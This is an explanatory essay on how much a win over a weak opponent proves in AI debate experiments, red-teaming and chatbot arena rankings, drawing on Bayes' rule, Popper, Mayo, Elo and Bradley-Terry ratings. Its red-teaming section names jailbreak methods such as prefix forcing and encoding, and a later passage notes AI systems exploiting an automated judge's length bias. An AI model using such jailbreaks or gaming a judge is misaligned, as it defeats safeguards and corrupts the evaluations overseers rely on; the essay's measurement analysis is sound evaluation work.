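# What a Win Over a Weak Opponent Shows in AI Debate, Red-Teaming and Arena Rankings

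## Opponents, judges and wins in three kinds of test

Adversarial evaluation tests a system or a claim by setting an opponent against it and recording who wins. AI researchers use it when they have two language models argue before a judge, hire people to attack a model's safeguards, or let chatbots compete for the public's votes. Courts used the method long before, with a prosecution, a defence and a jury. People usually conclude from a win that the answer is true, the system is safe or the model is better. How well a win supports that conclusion depends partly on how good the opponent was.

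A murder case from Alabama shows the difficulty. In 1985 a robber in Birmingham killed two restaurant managers and shot at a third, who survived. State examiners concluded that all six bullets police recovered came from a revolver taken from Anthony Ray Hinton's house. No other evidence linked Hinton to the two murders. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that he could spend no more than $1,000 on an expert, so he hired the only person who would work for that sum, Andrew Payne, whom he thought inadequate. Payne told the jury that corrosion in the barrel made it impossible to match the bullets to the revolver with certainty. Under cross-examination he admitted that he had struggled to use the microscope at the state laboratory and that he had one eye. The jury convicted Hinton and recommended a death sentence.

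The jury learned something about the bullets from the testimony of two experienced examiners, but almost nothing from Payne's defeat, because he would probably have lost whether or not the bullets matched. (The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it was close to 1.) Three better-qualified experts later examined the same evidence and could not match any bullet to the revolver. Payne had said much the same, and two Alabama courts took this similarity as a reason to let the conviction stand. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the jury had not believed Payne and might have believed someone more competent. In 2015, the State's own examiners could not tell whether the bullets came from the revolver, prosecutors dropped the case, and Hinton went free (Associated Press, 2015).

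The trial had a claim, an opponent who contested it, a judge (here the jury) and a recorded outcome. Tests of AI systems have the same parts. The judge in such a test is the person, model or mechanical scoring rule that decides the outcome.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's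 preference may change with every statement. If Bob is the winner when the debate ends, people conclude that his answer is right.

Later experiments use a somewhat narrower protocol, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less or is less able. Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, and even agree, but in most experiments the researchers assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked a question about a short story that both debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously over three rounds, with a tool that marked genuine quotations, and the judge read the transcript and picked an answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through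 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, withheld no text and relied on a difference in ability. A strong model argued both sides, and laypeople or weaker models judged.

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand, or may have needed only one good adviser. Researchers therefore compare debate with two other protocols. In direct answering, the judge gets the question without any argument. In consultancy, a single model (the consultant) argues unopposed for one answer while the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues took consultancy from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They ran it once with the consultant on the correct side and once on the incorrect side, as did *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), so that a judge who trusted every consultant would be right half the time. The roles are different in *Debate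 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, and direct answering means that the judge model attempts the task itself.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail or cause harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it broadly enough to include any organised search for a system's weaknesses or for ways to misuse it. A common form is the jailbreak, in which the attacker alters a request that the model should refuse, for instance by telling the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here's" or by converting the text to a computer encoding. The judge then labels the response a success or failure for the attacker.

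The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge labels a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the figure means little without its scoring rule. Suppose an attacker tries fifty versions of one harmful request and gets through once. The success rate is 2 per cent if the tester counts attempts and 100 per cent if the tester counts requests. The rate also depends on the judge. The tester wants to know whether the behaviour itself was unacceptable, but a program that searches responses for certain words may miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. People read a low rate as a sign that the system is safe, and they are most likely to do so after a clean result, meaning an exercise that records no failure at all.

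### Arena rankings

An arena ranking orders chatbots by the results of many paired comparisons. The best-known site is Arena, which grew out of a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, and went by Chatbot Arena and LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor may continue the conversation and then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The names appear after the vote. The platform picks the two models, and the visitor sets the question and judges the answers.

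According to Arena's *FAQ*, only these blind votes count towards the ranking. A statistical procedure called the Bradley-Terry model converts them into one rating per chatbot. The ratings resemble chess players' Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Readers of the ranking conclude that a higher-ranked chatbot is better.

| Test | Claim | Opponent | Judge | Recorded outcome |
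|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | This answer is true | A model arguing for another answer | A person or model who knows less or is less able | The answer that the judge picks |
| Red-teaming | This system is safe | People or programs attacking the system | A person, a model or a scoring rule | Attack success rate |
| Arena ranking | This model is better | The other chatbot in each pairing | The visitor who votes | Votes, then a rating |

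Debaters and chatbots do the same job as their opponents, so a judge can see how well the loser performed. In red-teaming, however, the system under attack wins when every attack fails, and an attack success rate of zero doesn't show whether the attackers were skilled or barely trying.

### Weak opponents and badly specified opponents

A weak opponent is one that would usually lose whether or not the claim under test is true. Payne was a weak opponent. Bob would be one too if he had never heard of expedited passports, because he couldn't answer Alice's objection and Alaska would win even if Bali were the better choice. In red-teaming, a weak opponent might be a newcomer who has only an afternoon and doesn't know the published attacks. In an arena, it might be a small or outdated chatbot that loses to nearly every recent one.

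A badly specified opponent may be very capable, but its task, incentives, information or rules keep it from making the challenge that matters. One way to tell this fault from weakness is to imagine a far more capable opponent under the same arrangements. The change would matter if the original opponent was weak, as in Birmingham, where a better toolmark examiner would have changed what the jury heard. It would make little difference if the arrangements were at fault.

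If a red team only runs a fixed list of prompts, a skilled attacker would get about the same score as an unskilled one. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to write down a threat model, which states what counts as a harmful response, what attackers want and what means they have. If the threat model includes attackers who learn from their failures, a fixed list does not represent them. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models to obey the right instruction when instructions conflict, supplemented such a static test with a live one. Its researchers recruited 127 remote workers, told them to keep refining their attacks and offered a bounty for success, usually $510 for each pairing of a system with a type of task. This gave the workers a suitable task and a reason to succeed, but did not by itself make them skilled, so a well-specified opponent can still be weak.

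In debate experiments, bad specification can come from how the debaters were trained. Developers commonly refine language models with human ratings of their outputs, and Khan and colleagues note that models trained this way lean towards honesty and tend to argue poorly for wrong answers. A researcher who assigns such a model the false side gets an opponent that can mislead but may make little effort to. The model may also drift from its side. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters would converge on the same position in different words, so they required each one to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned view. If the true answer beats such an opponent, the experimenter may conclude that debate protects a judge against deception, but the experiment did not include the determined, skilful liar needed to test that claim.

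In arena rankings, the trouble can come from the voters. If visitors favour long answers with headings and bold type, a chatbot that gives accurate answers in plain paragraphs will lose votes to a less accurate rival. This is a fault in the judge, but it has the same effect on the opponent as a bad rule, because the losing chatbot had no way to make its accuracy count. Arena's researchers responded with a statistical correction, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which separates the effect of length and formatting from the rest of the rating. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025. It is open to dispute whether the correction removes a bias, because, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out, it cannot settle whether style distracts voters from quality or is part of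 quality. For a reader who wants clear explanations, a well-placed heading may be a real merit.

### Relative strength, worst-case safety and truth

People take wins to show three different things, and a weak opponent damages each of them differently.

Relative strength compares players on certain tasks before a certain judge. Its natural measure is the win rate, the share of contests a player wins against one or more stated opponents. Beating a weak opponent still shows which player is stronger. A chess master who beats a beginner is stronger than the beginner, but the win does not show how much stronger, or how the master would do against anyone else. What counts as strength also depends on the judge's standard. *What Wins a Vote?* describes arena rankings as measures of human preference, not direct measures of factual accuracy or technical capability. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly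 finds that preference votes reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly encourage correctness, honesty and safety. First place in an arena is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers are true or that nobody can misuse it.

A system is safe in the worst case if no attack within a stated range will make it do serious harm. An attack success rate is an average. If p(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds, and q(a) is that attack's share of the test, the rate estimates the sum of q(a) × p(a) over all the attacks in the test. Worst-case safety depends on the largest p(a) in the stated range, including attacks that nobody tested. If a model resists 999 prompts out of 1,000 but always gives way to the other one, its attack success rate is 0.1 per cent, yet an attacker who knows that prompt will succeed every time. A single serious success refutes a claim of worst-case safety, whereas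 failed attacks support it only to the extent that the attackers came close to what a real adversary could do. Worst-case safety against attacks is also only part of safety as Bengio and colleagues define it, because they include harm from malfunctions, which need no attacker.

Whether an answer is true does not depend on the players, just as whether the six bullets came from the revolver does not depend on who testified. Inferring that the winning side is right requires a further premise about the contest. Irving and colleagues' premise is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

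Debate experiments measure strength and truth separately. Khan and colleagues measure a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate, which they calculate from the judge's choices alone. They average over both assignments of the answers because some answers are easier to defend than others. Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, requires an answer key. The key can also be used to calculate the truth advantage, which is how much more often a debater wins when assigned the correct answer than when assigned the wrong one. A debater that nearly always wins on either side is very strong but has almost no truth advantage, so its wins provide little evidence about which answer is correct.

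Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to show how one contest can be evidence about both the players and their moves. An amateur who watches two professionals play can count the score and infer that the winner is probably the better player, without understanding the moves. The game is also evidence about which opening moves were good, because a strong opponent would have punished a bad one. A professional can open almost anywhere on the board against a beginner and still win, so that win is weak evidence that the opening was good.

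## How far a win should change what we believe

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and a reader can use it to calculate how weak such evidence is. Take a claim that is either true or false, such as "this answer is correct" or "this system is safe". The claim wins a contest if the debater defending it persuades the judge, or if the attackers fail to break the system. By Bayes' rule,

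P(true after a win) = P(true) × P(win if true) / P(win)

The probability that the claim is false after a win has the same form, with P(false) × P(win if false) on top. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(win) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(win if true) / P(win if false)

Odds here are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 0.80. The prior odds describe a reader's belief before the contest, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The contest affects the posterior odds only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. Against a weak opponent, its top and bottom are both close to 1, so the ratio is too.

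### A strong opponent and a weak one

In an invented example, a reader starts undecided about a claim, with prior odds of 1. Against a strong opponent, the debater defending it wins 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. A win therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4, and raises the reader's probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.80. Against a weak opponent, the same debater wins 99 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 95 per cent if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.04, and a win raises the probability only to about 0.51, even though a debater defending a true claim wins more often against the weak opponent.

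A loss to the weak opponent should change the reader's belief much more than a win. A true claim loses to it once in a hundred contests and a false claim five times, so the likelihood ratio for a loss is 0.2, and an undecided reader's probability that the claim is true drops from 0.5 to 0.17. A loss to the strong opponent lowers it slightly less, to 0.20. But an undecided reader should expect the weak opponent to win only 3 per cent of the time, so a contest with it will almost certainly raise confidence slightly, with a small chance of lowering it steeply.

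If the contests were independent, ten wins over the weak opponent would multiply the odds by 1.51 and raise the probability to 0.60. It would take 34 wins over the weak one to match a single win over the strong opponent.

However, repeated contests with one opponent are rarely independent. An attacker who doesn't know the trick that would break a system on Monday probably won't know it on Tuesday. In the extreme case, where the same opponent always gets the same result against the same claim, ten wins are no more informative than one and the reader stays at 0.51. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red-teaming by counting a hundred prompts from one expert, each adjusted in light of the last, as one trial. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

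### An opponent of unknown strength

Often the reader doesn't know how good the opponent was. If it is equally likely to be the strong one or the weak one, averaging the figures above gives a win probability of 0.895 for a true claim and 0.575 for a false one. The likelihood ratio for a win is then about 1.56, which raises the reader's probability to 0.61. This ratio is well below the midpoint between 4 and 1.04 because false claims win mostly against the weak opponent.

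A win should also lower the reader's estimate of the opponent's strength. A strong opponent loses half its contests and a weak one loses 97 per cent, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, one win lowers the chance that the opponent was strong from 0.50 to 0.34. Further wins add little support for the claim, because a long unbroken run is to be expected if the opponent is very weak as well as if the claim is true. Even if the contests are independent once the opponent's strength is fixed, the probability that the claim is true is 0.63 after two wins and still 0.63 after ten, by which point there is only a 7 per cent chance that the opponent was strong.

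### Discrimination matters more than strength

An opponent can be useless in the opposite way, by beating true and false claims alike. Kaur gives illustrative figures for two red-teaming campaigns. The first succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so if it fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. The second succeeds against 90 per cent of both, perhaps because its scoring rule counts harmless replies as successes, so its failure does not change the odds. Both campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models, so readers cannot tell them apart if a tester publishes only that rate.

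An opponent is useful for its discrimination, meaning how much better it does against false claims than against true ones. Greater strength helps only if it increases discrimination. Better attackers do this if they break more flawed systems without also appearing to break sound ones, and more persuasive debaters do it if the extra skill benefits the side arguing for the truth more than the side arguing against it.

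A tester can estimate how often an opponent catches a false claim by trying the opponent on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The false-alarm rate, how often the opponent reports a flaw in a sound system, is harder to estimate because the tester would need a system known to be sound. A cautious tester can assume the highest plausible false-alarm rate, which gives a lower limit on how well the opponent discriminates between flawed and sound systems.

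### Popper and Mayo on severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper came to a similar view of testing without using likelihood ratios. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child, and said his confidence came from "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. In Popper's view, Adler could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. If a theory's supporters can fit every case to it whether or not it is true, each fit has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand fits do not change the odds.

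Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. If astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse had found no such shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that confirming evidence should count only when it comes from "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". He called a theory that survives such attempts "corroborated".

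Popper would not have accepted the figure of 0.80 in the worked example. In *Corroboration*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he calls the whole problem of the probability of hypotheses misconceived and wants scientists to assess "what tests, what trials" a hypothesis has withstood. On this view, a win over a strong opponent improves the claim's record but leaves open how probable the claim is. Popper also wanted testers to look for faults "where these might be expected in the light of all our knowledge" (quoted in Mayo, 2006, *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*). A red team that tries only last year's jailbreaks doesn't meet that standard, however hard it works.

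Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has tried to make Popper's idea exact. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) gives the weakest form of her severity requirement, under which there is no evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with it and had little or no ability to find its flaws. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". The full requirement, which she restates in *Severe Testing* (2025), has two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim would, with high probability, have done less well on the test if it were false. The second condition concerns what the test could find, so sincere effort alone does not satisfy it. A newcomer who spends an afternoon sincerely trying to break a model may have almost no chance of succeeding.

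In a contest with two outcomes, the severity of a win is the probability that the claim would have lost if it were false, or 1 − P(win if false). The table compares severity with the likelihood ratio. Each case starts from even prior odds.

| Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One win over the strong opponent | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
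| One win over the weak opponent | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Ten independent wins over the weak opponent | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One win over an opponent of unknown strength | 0.895 | 0.575 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| One win over a nearly unbeatable opponent | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The two measures agree about weak opponents but disagree in the last row, where the opponent is nearly unbeatable. Severity is very high there because a false claim would almost certainly have lost, but a true claim would almost certainly have lost too. Mayo's first condition does not necessarily exclude this case. In one version, which she developed with Aris Spanos, the data agree with a claim if they are more probable when it is true than when it is false, and here the probability of a win is 0.06 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Severity is therefore a good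 warning against weak opponents, but to judge how much a win adds, a reader also needs to know how often a true claim would have won.

### The Bayesian objection and Mayo's reply

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that severity should affect how anyone interprets a result. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis made the observed data, not on what else might have happened. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree that the likelihood ratio stays the same however severe the test was, but they want researchers to consider severity when they design the test. A good design will probably yield strong evidence for one side or the other. They measure this by the average absolute value of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over all the results that might occur. With logarithms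 to base 2, the contest with the strong opponent scores 2 and the contest with the weak one scores 0.13, so a tester can expect, before anyone plays, to learn little from the weak opponent.

Van Dongen and colleagues also object that Mayo doesn't compare the claim with a specific rival claim. Their example is the claim that 90 per cent of swans are white. Seeing one white swan is decisive against the rival claim that all swans are black, but only weak evidence against the rival claim that fewer than 80 per cent are white.

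Mayo uses the same swan against her opponents. The white swan gives them an infinite likelihood ratio over "all swans are black", but it does not rule out that 30 per cent of swans are white, or 60. The rival hypothesis is a weak opponent. The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems. Suppose a model refuses twenty harmful requests, and the tester compares the hypothesis that it is perfectly safe with the hypothesis that it complies half the time. The likelihood ratio is about a million in favour of perfect safety, but it falls to 1.2 if the rival hypothesis is that the model complies once in a hundred requests.

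Mayo aims this criticism at tests that compare two hypotheses when others are possible, and she exempts Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian can avoid the problem by calculating P(win if false) as an average over all the ways the claim could be false. This requires deciding how probable each of them is, and for rare failures in an AI system there may be little evidence to base that on. The calculation in this section depends on those probabilities as much as on the opponent, which is a good reason to report the likelihood ratio against more than one rival hypothesis.

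### When the tester picks the contests

Mayo's other complaint is about selection. She recalls the Texas marksman who draws a circle around a cluster of bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. A researcher whose drug trial has failed can do much the same by searching the data until some group of patients seems to have benefited. The likelihood ratio for that group may be large, but the researcher would probably have found some such group even if the drug were useless. Some Bayesians would respond by giving the claim a low prior probability. Mayo thinks this misses the point, because the search weakened the test, regardless of what anyone believed about the drug beforehand.

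Her book describes clinical trials that Duke University ran between 2007 and 2010, which promised cancer patients a treatment tailored to them by a prediction model. The developers were supposed to check the model on samples they had not used to build it. A student complained that they had kept only the samples the model fitted best and removed more than half of the originals. Removing the samples that fit worst makes a test easier to pass, just as removing the strongest opponents makes a contest easier to win. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the samples used to build the model separate from those used to test it, the model predicted no better than chance.

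Hidden losses similarly weaken the evidence that a win provides. Suppose a developer runs five independent contests against strong opponents and announces one win without mentioning the others. A reader who uses the figures 0.8 and 0.2 will get a likelihood ratio of 4. But the reader has learned only that the developer had at least one win to announce. The probability of that is almost 1 if the claim is true and 0.67 if it is false, so the ratio is about 1.49 and the reader should raise the probability of the claim only to 0.60. The announced win is therefore no stronger as evidence than ten independent wins over the weak opponent. If the developer ran ten contests, the ratio is 1.12.

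A Bayesian can allow for hidden losses if the reader knows or can guess the rule for reporting. Bayesians and Mayo disagree more sharply when the tester discloses every contest but decides when to stop as the results come in. Suppose a tester plays the strong opponent until wins outnumber losses by one. Each loss cancels a win, so a Bayesian will always put the likelihood ratio at that point at 4. Mayo would object that if the claim is false, the tester now has a 25 per cent chance of eventually reaching that point, compared with a 20 per cent chance of winning a single contest. The Bayesian has a good answer in this example, because if the claim is true the tester is certain to reach that point eventually, and 1 divided by 0.25 is still 4.

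Mayo replies that this protection holds only when there are two exact hypotheses, both fixed in advance, and one of them must be true. Otherwise the error can grow without limit. A researcher who tests whether an average is exactly zero, and keeps collecting data until the result looks statistically significant, will eventually reject the hypothesis even if it is true. AI testers rarely have two exact hypotheses, so their readers have good reason to ask why the testing stopped when it did.

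Choosing the opponent can weaken the evidence from a win more than hiding losses does. If readers don't know who the opponent was, but think that a developer would pick a weak one nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio for a win falls from 1.56 to 1.11. It can even fall below 1 if the developer knows whether a system is flawed, sends strong attackers against a sound system and weak attackers against a flawed one, and announces only that the system held out. If sound systems then hold out 80 per cent of the time and flawed ones 95 per cent, the ratio is 0.84, and a reader who knows how the developer picks attackers should trust the system slightly less after the announcement. If the developer had named the attackers, that reader could have told from the choice alone whether the system was flawed.

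Popper wanted researchers to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. Kaur similarly wants AI developers to register the kinds of harm, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. Kaur also wants independent evaluators, because better methods can't remove the conflict of interest when a company tests its own product.

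## How Elo-style ratings allow for weak opponents

A defender of rankings could accept all this and reply that ratings already discount easy wins. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well 29 language models recommend industrial repairs, argues that a model that consistently beats weaker models earns a lower rating than one that beats stronger models. The arithmetic supports this argument, at least where the contests are not too one-sided.

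### What a win is worth

Arpad Elo's formula, which he designed for chess, gives player A's expected score against player B from their ratings, Ra and Rb:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. Between equals the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. After the game, A's rating changes by

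K × (actual score − expected score)

and B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. The organiser chooses K, which controls how fast ratings move. With K = 32, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points. A player rated 400 points above the opponent gains only 2.9 points for a win and drops 29.1 for a loss. If the ratings are accurate, this player wins about ten games in every eleven, and the one loss cancels the gains from the ten wins. Nobody can expect to climb by seeking out weak opponents.

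That argument fails if the expected score is wrong. Until October 2025, FIDE, the international chess federation, treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400 when calculating expected scores. In September, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who needed more games to qualify for a major tournament, won all 11 of his games against players rated no higher than 2250. According to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), each win brought him 0.8 points. With the K of 10 that applies to top players, Elo's formula would give someone rated 2800 only 0.4 points for beating a 2250 player, and 0.03 for beating an 1800 player. FIDE now uses the true gap for anyone rated 2650 or above.

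The new rule may overcorrect. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) cites figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas showing that players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5 per cent in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. The expected score was 92 per cent under the old rule, and in FIDE's tables it is 100 per cent once the gap reaches 750 points. A grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 out of 13 in such games would therefore have gained 5 points under the old rule but would lose 5 under the new one. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura soon lost 3.4 points for scoring 5.5 out of 6 at a Canadian tournament. A small error in predicting rare upsets can thus determine whether a player gains or loses points from easy games.

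### Fitting all the contests at once

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, with K = 32, and each wins ten of their twenty games. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, A finishes about 130 points behind, and if the order is reversed, A finishes ahead by the same amount. Giving recent games more weight makes some sense for chess players, whose form changes, but not for a language model that its developer hasn't changed.

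The order of games matters particularly when an opponent turns out to be weak. A newcomer often starts with an average rating, so an average player who beats one gains 16 points, the same as for beating an equal. If the newcomer then loses every other game, the Elo system does not take those points back.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids both problems because it uses all the results together. It gives each player i a strength θi and sets

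P(i beats j) = e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj)

This is the same curve as Elo's if one unit of θ equals about 174 rating points. A computer then searches for the strengths that make all the results most probable. With those strengths, each player's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number. A model that wins 90 of its 100 contests gets a rating of about 1382 if all its opponents are rated 1000, and 1782 if they are all rated 1400. If later results lower those opponents' ratings, the model's rating also falls in the next fit.

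*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), which ranks AI agents that operate a computer, shows that Elo's update after each contest is a single small step towards the Bradley-Terry solution. Voters see the Elo rating straight away, but the platform publishes the Bradley-Terry one. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a ranking based on researchers' votes, also uses Bradley-Terry because Elo ratings depend on the order of contests. Both platforms count a tie as half a win for each side.

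This adjustment for opponents matters most when players have faced different ones. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that if a platform pairs players uniformly at random, then with enough data Bradley-Terry ratings put them in the same order as their average win rates. *DiagnosticIQ* gave all its models the same questions and compared the models with one another, so its ratings needed little adjustment for opponents, and they had a 0.993 correlation with the models' plain accuracy scores.

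### Where lopsided contests leave a rating uncertain

Turning Elo's formula round gives the rating gap that a score S implies:

gap = 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

The gap grows slowly around 50 per cent and very fast near 100.

| Share of contests won | Implied gap | Added by another half a percentage point | Information per contest (even contest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 191 | 4.7 | 0.75 |
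| 90% | 382 | 9.9 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 798 | 121 | 0.04 |

If a strong model meets a weak one 100 times and wins 98, the implied rating gap is 676 points. With 99 wins it is 798, and with 100 it is infinite. A model that truly wins 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of winning all 100, so the estimate would often be infinite. Between equally strong models, one extra win in 100 would move the estimate by only 7 points.

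The last column comes from the statistical information in a contest, which is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the stronger player wins. This product is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0099 when p is 99 per cent, so a tester would need about 25 times as many of the lopsided contests to measure a gap equally well. According to Kovuru and Jannu, the margin of error for contests between equals is still about 68 points either way after 100 contests and about 22 after 1,000.

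Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. A win favours a rating gap of 800 points over one of 700 by a ratio of only 1.01. The rating system is right to give few points for such a win, but doing so adds no information about the size of the gap.

An unbeaten model has no finite Bradley-Terry rating. Kovuru and Jannu cite the mathematician Lester Ford's condition that a solution exists only if a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every player to every other. In practice they subtract a small penalty for extreme strengths, which keeps every rating finite, but the ratings can then depend heavily on the size of the penalty. If one model beats another ten times out of ten and neither plays anyone else, their penalty puts the gap at about 1,360 points, and one ten times larger puts it at about 1,010. CoArena withholds a fitted rating until an agent has 30 rated contests, because before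 then the number may reflect the penalty more than the results.

### Pairing players of similar rating

A platform that chooses the pairings can avoid most lopsided contests. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking based on votes from people using ordinary apps. A new model first plays the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of those contests, it next plays the model in the middle of the upper half, and otherwise the one in the middle of the lower half. The platform keeps halving the range in this way until it has a rough rating for the new model. After that, the model mainly plays others whose ratings are within a set distance of its own.

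The rating gap between paired models should not be too small. Suppose a tester has 1,000 votes to measure the gap between two models that are 800 points apart. If every vote compares the two directly, the standard error is about 55 points. It falls to 38 if the tester splits the votes between two pairings, matching each model against a third one rated halfway between them. It rises to 92 if the tester spreads the votes along a chain of seven intermediate models, 100 points apart, because each link adds error. If any link has no votes, the data contain no information about how the two models compare.

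Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with 100 models rated between 400 and 1400. The fitted ratings came closest to the true ones when the limit was around 150 points, at which the stronger model wins at most 70 per cent of the time. In related calculations, the best limit reduced the total variance of the ratings, compared with random pairing, by 37 per cent with 10,000 contests and by 32 per cent with a million.

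### Scoring every model against one baseline

Some benchmarks instead compare every model with one fixed opponent, usually with another language model as the judge. This requires fewer comparisons, because their number grows with the number of models rather than the number of pairs. In AlpacaEval, each model answers 805 instructions, and its win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the fixed opponent's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for answer length after it emerged that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases.

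*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the versions now in use. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, as both baseline and judge. In Arena-Hard v2.0, models are compared with OpenAI's o3-mini on 500 difficult prompts and with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 250 creative writing prompts. The models that joined Arena's rankings in October 2026 included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). For models like these, a baseline from early 2025 or before is likely to be a weak opponent.

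A Bradley-Terry fit cannot change the order of models that have each met only the baseline, because each model's rating is then just the gap from the baseline implied by its win rate. On Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, a model that wins 99.5 per cent would be rated 121 points above one that wins 99 per cent, though it wins on only about four more prompts.

A baseline that is too strong hides differences between models in the same way. Lushtaku and colleagues tested eight open models, and five won between 0 and 4 per cent of their comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.0. When each model played 1,000 contests against a mixture of opponents from Arena's data, the estimated ratings of those five ranged from 357 to 643.

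Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They had judge models compare every pair of 22 models on Arena-Hard's prompts, then checked how well they could recover the resulting ranking with only one of the 22 as the baseline. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With one judge, the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B gave a tau of 0.957 as the baseline. The strongest model, o3, gave 0.818, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, gave 0.827.

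The main reason was that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45 per cent of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61 per cent with o3-mini, the highest for any baseline. If one model does better than another on 55 per cent of the informative prompts, a tester would need 617 informative prompts to detect this reliably. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than the 750 in Arena-Hard.

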